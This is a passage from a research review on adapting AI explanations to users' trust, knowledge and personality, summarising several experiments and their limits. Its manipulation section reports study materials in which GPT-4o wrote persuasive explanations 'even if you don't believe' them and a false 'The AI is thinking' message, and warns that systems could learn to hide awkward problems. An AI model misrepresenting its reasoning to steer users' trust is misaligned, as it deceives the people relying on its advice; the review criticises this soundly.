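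Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. All the results for counter-explanations and most of those for supporting explanations were statistically significant. These results cover only disagreements at moments of high or low trust, and the benefit of counter-explanations was smaller across all disagreements. A version that used both kinds of explanation had the highest accuracy and the least inappropriate reliance in both settings where Srinivasan and Thomason tried it.

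Showing explanations every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time came across many misleading ones and lost trust in them all. People may also read an explanation more carefully when it is rare. Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from that of good timing by showing another group the same number of explanations at random moments.

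Another experiment, with laypeople and the standard AI, tested pauses without explanations. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after they saw the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down. A ten-second message before the advice, "The AI is thinking...", did not help when trust was low. Slowing people down could still explain some of the benefit of supporting explanations, which came with a 15-second wait after the advice, because no low-trust group had that wait without an explanation.

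Explanations can change later trust, which also weakens the comparisons because the low-trust moments in one group may involve different kinds of people from those in another. People with persistently low trust also contribute more of these moments. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the results by person, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough disagreements at the relevant level of trust.

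They then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, for 60 people who answered the science questions. The model reasoned through each question ten times and gave its most common answer as advice. Half of the participants got adaptive explanations. They saw one of the model's arguments for its answer when their trust was low, and an argument for the other answer when their trust was high, if any of the ten attempts had reached it.

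| | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This test was closer to real use because the researchers no longer controlled when the AI was right, and because the arguments came from the same model as the advice. But it was still a quiz on school science, and no doctors took part.

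### Estimating trust without asking

In all these experiments, participants told the system how much they trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone. They developed five methods using 45 recorded sessions and tested them on 30 others.

One method used the AI's accuracy on the last five questions, and another compared the AI's record with the user's own. A third kept a running score:

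new estimate = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 when the AI is right and −1 when it is wrong. If r is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.2 after one error. The fourth method also weighted each outcome by the AI's stated confidence. The fifth was a regression model that predicted how much trust would change after each question.

On the new sessions, the estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with reported trust. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for recognising either high or low trust. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that found half of the low-trust moments and was wrong in half of its alarms would score 0.5. A system that relied on such a method would often argue for its advice to people who already trusted the system too much.

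Behaviour might still reveal trust despite these results. The first four methods did not use whether the user had accepted the AI's advice, which is the main evidence in hidden-state models such as OPTIMo. They also could not account for people starting with different levels of trust, such as 3 for one person and 8 for another.

For now, asking users to rate their trust is more practical. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust after every decision with people who never did. Accuracy was 61.9% with ratings and 60.2% without, and over-reliance was 34.8% with ratings and 37.2% without. Earlier studies of requested feedback lacked this comparison, which suggests that a quick rating does little to change behaviour in a short task. People who make many decisions a day, such as radiologists, might still object to rating their trust each time.

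In real workplaces, the correct answer is also rarely available after every decision. Without it, a system cannot track the AI's accuracy or determine what the user has learned from the outcome.

### Changing only the order

In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (November 2026), Munduku and Negre changed the order of an explanation's sentences but not their wording. They first had 122 people write about four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit delivery. Each offer came with six facts, on price, access, main features, experience conditions, availability and terms of use. Software then estimated which kinds of fact each person emphasised. Someone who wrote mostly about cost would later see the price first. If a person tended to mention two kinds of fact together, the software also put those sentences next to each other.

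The same people then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with six explanatory sentences. In one explanation the order of the sentences followed the reader's own profile, in another it followed a different participant's profile, and in a third it followed the average profile of all the other participants. For the fourth, the language model Mistral-7B chose the order after receiving the reader's profile and the new sentences. The text then disappeared, and participants answered two questions about it.

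| Order based on | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model's choice | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Explanations adapted to people's own profiles led to significantly better comprehension than each of the alternatives. The differences in acceptance were small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform users without persuading them, although a larger study might find an effect on acceptance.

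A gain of 13 to 23 percentage points is remarkably large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read at their own pace, so the result needs replication. The gain also varied between recommendations, and for the concert, people answered 78.3% of questions correctly with the language model's order but 73.4% with the order based on their own profile. The questions tested memory as well as understanding, because people could no longer see the text when they answered. They were about the events, not about how an AI had selected them, so the study provides little evidence about interpretability. Munduku and Negre also did not compare their method with asking people which facts mattered to them.

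The researchers built each profile before the test and never updated it, so their method covers only the first three steps of the loop, once each. They cite a 2025 robot system by Gebellí and colleagues that comes closer to adapting to experience, because it models what each user already knows and adjusts how detailed its explanations are.

### Adapting to personality

The strongest argument for personalising explanations is that the same explanation can help one person and harm another. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports such a case in a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems. The program uses machine learning to recognise students who are learning poorly and gives them hints. Some students could also read why they had received each hint. Students who scored low on conscientiousness learned more with these explanations, while highly conscientious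 students learned less. Students with a low need for cognition, meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, paid less attention to the explanations.

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) redesigned the program for students who scored low on both traits. The first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box prompted them to confirm. The analysis compared 20 students who used this version with 16 who had to open the explanations themselves.

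Students with the new version looked at the explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the others. They also made about 70% of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test, compared with 20% for the others. They tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but these differences were not significant.

This result supports the new design but is a weak test of personalisation. All the students had low scores on both traits, so the new version might help students with high scores just as much. To find out, researchers would need to give both versions to those students too. The experimenters also selected the students with questionnaires, so the program did not detect anyone's personality.

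The students' behaviour does show why updating matters. They looked at the opening page for about 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, and for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on. Of the seven students who dismissed the box and closed the explanation anyway, four had already spent more than 27 seconds in the explanations on an earlier occasion, so the program was urging them to read material they had partly seen. Bahel and colleagues suggest that the program stop opening explanations automatically once a student's attention declines.

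Conati and colleagues report early attempts to infer users' traits while they use a system. Action logs from the tutoring program predicted whether a student was conscientious with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. Eye tracking predicted reading ability with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds. In a music recommender, predictions of need for cognition reached only 67% accuracy, and not until the task was nearly over. Because traits are stable, a system could instead measure them once with a short questionnaire. Automatic inference is more useful for states that change too often to ask about.

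### Learning what works for each person

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Modiste, a tool that learns by trial and error which kind of help suits each user. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks one of several options for each case and learns only from the result of the option it picked. The options included no help, an AI's prediction, and the consensus of several experts.

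One version of Modiste estimates the user's error rate with each option from the most similar past cases. It then gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, because it knows less about them:

score = estimated error rate − bonus for uncertainty

The option with the lowest score wins. The same method could choose between explanations for a radiologist:

| Explanation | Similar cases | Her errors | Error rate | Bonus | Score |
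|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 25 | 10 | 40% | 8 | 32 |
| Sentence | 25 | 5 | 20% | 8 | 12 |
| Comparable X-rays | 4 | 1 | 25% | 20 | 5 |

Explanations in sentences have the lowest error rate so far, but four cases are too few to judge by, so the system would show comparable X-rays next. This is sensible for a quiz, but in a hospital it puts patients at risk, because the doctor will sometimes get an explanation that is probably not the best available.

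In simulations, Modiste did better than fixed rules for users with certain patterns of expertise, and matched the best single option when personalising offered no advantage. Bhatt and colleagues also tested it with 80 people who classified images or answered exam questions, some with help from an early GPT-3.5 model, and concluded that personalised support can be useful in practice. Modiste requires the correct answer after every decision.

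Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep reacting to each kind of help in the same way. A radiologist who has just seen a misleading heatmap may ignore the next ten. Practice causes the same problem, because the algorithm can keep showing an explanation that helped her in the past even after she has learned everything in it. Developers could give older results less weight or include the latest trust rating in the description of each case.

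In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) designed a system with all five steps of the loop. A language model explains work plans for teams of robots and people, and the system chooses the detail, tone and format to suit AI experts, finance or administrative staff, or non-experts. It estimates how often each group accepts each style using the counting formula from the models of trust, starting with one imagined acceptance and one imagined rejection. In a demonstration scenario, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, an estimated acceptance rate of 30/39, or 77%. After further feedback brought the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate fell to 35/93, or 38%, and the system switched to a step-by-step list.

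The system also shortens its text when the user's predicted attention is low, but Vázquez and colleagues assumed these predictions would be available and did not build software to make them. In their survey of 32 people, participants chose the style of their second explanation themselves, so the survey tested asking people what they need rather than estimating it. Of the 96 ratings of detail, tone and format for a construction plan, 40 rose, 30 fell and 26 stayed the same, so people may not like an explanation better even when they get the style they asked for.

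Choosing explanations that users will accept has the same weakness that Silva and colleagues found in choosing explanations that users prefer. If users tend to reject explanations that raise awkward problems with a plan, the system will learn to avoid the styles that make those problems clear.

### When adapting becomes manipulation

A system that measures people's trust and then chooses words to change it could easily manipulate them. Some of the materials in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments raise this concern. Their instructions told GPT-4o to write a "convincing" explanation for each diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was correct. These explanations could not reflect the simulated AI's reasons for its answers, because it had none. A message that the AI was thinking was also false, because the AI did no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason say they do not condone misrepresenting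 an AI's beliefs to manipulate users, but these materials came close to such misrepresentation.

Low trust can also be justified. Someone who has just seen an AI fail four times out of five has good reason to doubt it, and a rule that responds to every low trust rating with a persuasive argument would discourage that doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should respond to a mismatch between trust and the AI's ability, not to the level of trust alone.

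The main reply to the concern that adaptive explanations manipulate users is that all explanations influence people, and fixed ones can also cause over-reliance. The adaptive explanations helped doctors reach more correct diagnoses, which is what the doctors wanted. Counter-explanations also give reasons against the system's own advice, and someone designing a system to manipulate users would have little reason to include them.

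The reply is convincing only if the explanations are true and users know that the system is adapting to them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI models their trust. Researchers could tell only half of the participants this and compare the groups. If adaptive explanations helped only the participants who weren't told, the benefit would depend on hiding the adaptation from users.

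A company that wanted people to use its product more could adopt the supporting explanations, leave out the counter-explanations, and truthfully advertise a fall in under-reliance. Some companies have a reason to do the opposite because, as Srinivasan and Thomason note, the maker of a clinical AI might be liable when doctors over-rely on it. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask for the rates of both under-reliance and over-reliance.

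Adapting explanations to trust may also be unfair to some users. Under the thresholds in the experiments, a doctor with a trust of 9 sees a reason to doubt the diagnosis that a doctor with a trust of 7 does not see. If the reason is serious, both should see it. A system could keep every reason available and adapt only which one it shows first. Munduku and Negre's method comes close, since it keeps all six sentences on the screen, but a designer could still put an important warning last.

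### Is a changing explainer harder to predict?

People learn how an AI behaves by noticing regularities, and explanations that adapt to the user can hide them. Suppose a radiologist rates her trust in the AI at 9, and the next warning comes with a reason to doubt it. She may conclude that the AI is unsure about this film, when it gave the reason because of her rating. A colleague with less trust could see the same warning with an argument in its favour, and neither would know why their explanations differed.

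Adaptive explanations improved decisions in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, so any confusion they caused did not outweigh the benefits. But the experiments did not test whether participants could predict the AI. In the driving experiment, the balanced assistant switched between types of explanation and did about as well as the one that always used sentences. This result is equally weak evidence that changing the format does little harm and that it helps.

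Designers can make adaptation easier to follow by having the system change one thing at a time and explain why. A message such as "You have accepted the last 20 suggestions, so here is a reason to check this one" would prevent the radiologist's misunderstanding and show her that the system is tracking her behaviour. Designers could also let her switch the adaptation off.

Explanations can also differ between users but stay consistent for each user over time. Munduku and Negre's rule gives a person the same order of topics for every recommendation, so a regular user could learn where to find the price. Participants saw their own order only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether learning the order helps.

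A longer experiment could directly measure whether adaptive explanations leave users with a poorer understanding of the AI. Two groups of radiologists would use the same AI for a month, one with fixed explanations and one with adaptive ones. Both would then predict the AI's output on new X-rays without explanations, as in the comprehension tests described earlier. If the adaptive group made better diagnoses during the month but worse predictions at the end, a hospital would have to weigh the better diagnoses against its staff's poorer understanding of the AI.
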